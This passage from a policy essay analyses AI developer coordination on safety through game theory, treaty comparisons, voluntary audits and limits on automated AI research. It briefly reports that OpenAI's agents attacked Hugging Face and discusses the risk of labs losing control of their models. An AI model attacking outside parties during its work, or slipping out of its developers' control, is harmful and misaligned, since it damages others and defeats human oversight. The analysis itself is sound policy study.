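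Common dates can help with this, and the White House accord now has some. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the six signatories agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards for their technical controls by 31 January 2027. This is a step towards simultaneous adoption, but the promises are still voluntary. The companies have also not agreed on when the auditors must finish, so a company could hire its auditor on time and still launch a model that the auditor has never examined.

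Voluntary schemes may work better with a regulator behind them. Askell and colleagues compare the American nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants, with Responsible Care, a chemical industry programme. Experts generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful, possibly because a government agency can monitor it and impose penalties.

**Limits on automated AI research.** A company that keeps people in charge of its research is less likely to lose control of its own models, so it gets some protection by acting alone. But a rival that automates its research may pull further ahead with each new model, because each model can help build the next. The rival could then create the danger the careful company was trying to avoid.

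Outsiders would also struggle to detect a violation. In June, Anthropic disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code, but that figure does not show who decides what the company researches. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Anthropic's Jack Clark and Marina Favaro wanted any coordinated slowdown to let developers verify that their rivals had slowed or stopped. They also wanted to prevent a bad actor from using the slowdown "to jump ahead in secret".

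Developers might be able to enforce a limit themselves by threatening to resume full automation if anyone cheats. Barrett says the threat must be severe enough to deter cheating, but those making it must also be better off carrying it out than not. He finds that both conditions are easier to meet in small groups, which is encouraging for an industry with about five frontier developers. According to The Decoder, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, would prefer developers to design their own mechanisms before the government steps in. But developers' threats would be of little use if they discovered the cheating only after the violator had an unbeatable lead.

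### How a problem changes class

A problem can move from one class to another when a measure becomes cheaper or the danger grows. In the earlier game, a developer will adopt the measure alone if its total sacrifice (the safety cost plus the sales its rival captures) is less than 1. If the sacrifice is between 1 and 4, it will adopt the measure only if it is confident enough that its rival will too. Above 4, it will skip the measure whatever its rival does. If the danger doubles, these boundaries rise to 2 and 8.

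| Total sacrifice | Original danger | Danger doubled |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Enforcement | Assurance |
| 3 | Assurance | Assurance |
| 1.5 | Assurance | Release |
| 0.5 | Release | Release |

For example, better software might cut thorough testing from eight weeks to one. That could reduce a developer's sacrifice from 5 to 0.5, and publishing the software would then be enough. For automated research, the sacrifice is the lost progress itself, so publishing is likely to be enough only if the danger is much greater.

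Costs and rules together help explain why the Montreal Protocol succeeded in protecting the ozone layer while the Kyoto Protocol did little to slow climate change. In a review of Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?*, Anomaly (2009) points out that ozone-destroying chemicals had fairly cheap substitutes, whereas clean energy was much more expensive than fossil fuels. Barrett emphasises the treaties' rules. Once enough countries had joined, the Montreal Protocol restricted trade with those that refused to comply. Kyoto set limits for only 38 wealthy countries, so the others could benefit without contributing.

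*Earth stewardship*, an article on environmental policy, explains that a prisoner's dilemma becomes a coordination problem if countries prefer to do their part once most others have committed, and that trade restrictions can help bring about this change. A similar rule for AI might deny advanced chips or government contracts to developers that stay outside an agreement. It would give hesitant companies a reason to join and assure the others that nobody could profit much by staying out.

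### Will better methods make agreements unnecessary?

Some important AI safety problems are technical, and developers will adopt good solutions to them without being told to. Bengio and colleagues say that worries about reliability and security are among the main obstacles to the use of AI agents. A developer that makes its agents more reliable can therefore expect to sell more of them, whatever its rivals do. Some people think most AI safety problems are like this.

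A big enough breakthrough could solve problems that now seem to need enforcement. If researchers found a cheap way to make any AI system reliably safe, however capable, developers would have much less reason to limit automated research or the overall pace of development. Similarly, the ozone treaty would have been much harder to agree on without cheap substitutes for the chemicals it restricted.

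But existing methods often go unused. Bengio and colleagues write that many recent AI incidents "have been preventable with existing methods", and that better methods are not enough without stronger incentives and accountability. For example, they consider the science of preventing AI-generated child abuse images comparatively mature. The main obstacles are getting companies to adopt common standards and making safeguards hard to remove. Barrett made a similar point about drug-resistant diseases in 2006, when effective ways to stop resistance existed but countries barely used them.

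The breakthrough also has to come before AI systems become dangerous enough to need it, and supporters of pacing want to slow development partly to give researchers that time. Even if it arrives in time, a perfectly obedient model could help a criminal if its developer had chosen not to add safeguards. The technical argument is therefore much stronger for accidents that hurt a developer's own customers than for misuse or the pace of development.

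### Will developers hold back once the danger is plain?

Others expect self-interest to produce restraint without an agreement. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leading firm slows down by itself when the danger is high enough. OpenAI's pause in training after the attack on Hugging Face is also some evidence for this, since no rival had promised to pause. Hirshleifer notes that disasters tend to bring out extraordinary unselfishness, because everyone's survival may depend on each person doing their duty.

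Developers also share an interest in avoiding a public disaster. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) compares the risk to Three Mile Island, the 1979 accident at an American nuclear power plant. A similar accident could make the public distrust the whole AI industry, so compulsory insurance might increase developers' profits as well as protect the public. But the paper treats this as a coordination problem that companies may need a mandate to solve, which is a reason to doubt that they would solve it on their own.

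Even when a danger is plain, not knowing where it begins weakens each developer's self-interested reason to prevent it. Suppose five developers know that they will each lose 8 in a disaster unless they make 10 units of cuts between them, and that each developer loses 1 for every unit it cuts. If the others have cut 8 units, the fifth will gladly cut the last 2, losing 2 rather than 8, which makes this an assurance problem.

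Now suppose the cuts needed could be anywhere from 0 to 20 units, with every amount equally likely. Each unit of cuts then lowers the chance of disaster by five percentage points, which is worth only 0.4 to the developer that gives up 1 to make it. No developer will make the cut, although it is worth 2 to the five together, so uncertainty about the threshold has turned the assurance problem into a prisoner's dilemma.

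Experiments have found a similar effect. Mengesha describes climate games in which players must together invest enough to avoid a catastrophe. When players are unsure where the threshold is or what will happen if they cross it, cooperation collapses, even among those who understand the danger and prefer to cooperate. Barrett's research suggests that negotiations can fail in the same way. According to the Stockholm Resilience Centre (2012), countries that know the best collective target may propose a weaker one, promise too little to meet it, and then do less than they promised.

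*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a review of research on AI safety and AI ethics, finds that papers on AI competition largely agree that it undermines precautions. They disagree mainly on whether developers and governments can make cooperation credible and enforceable.

Fear of losses can also restrain a company only so far, because it cannot lose more than it has. Askell and colleagues warn that companies may therefore give too little weight to the worst disasters. If a disaster would bankrupt a company, the company loses no more money when the disaster is ten times worse for the public. Its executives may still care about the public, or fear for their own lives, but rivals cannot easily tell how much.

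Self-interest is most likely to work when a failure is visible and hurts the company responsible, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. It is much less reliable when the risk of losing control of AI rises gradually, because no developer can tell which month of progress will make the risk too high.
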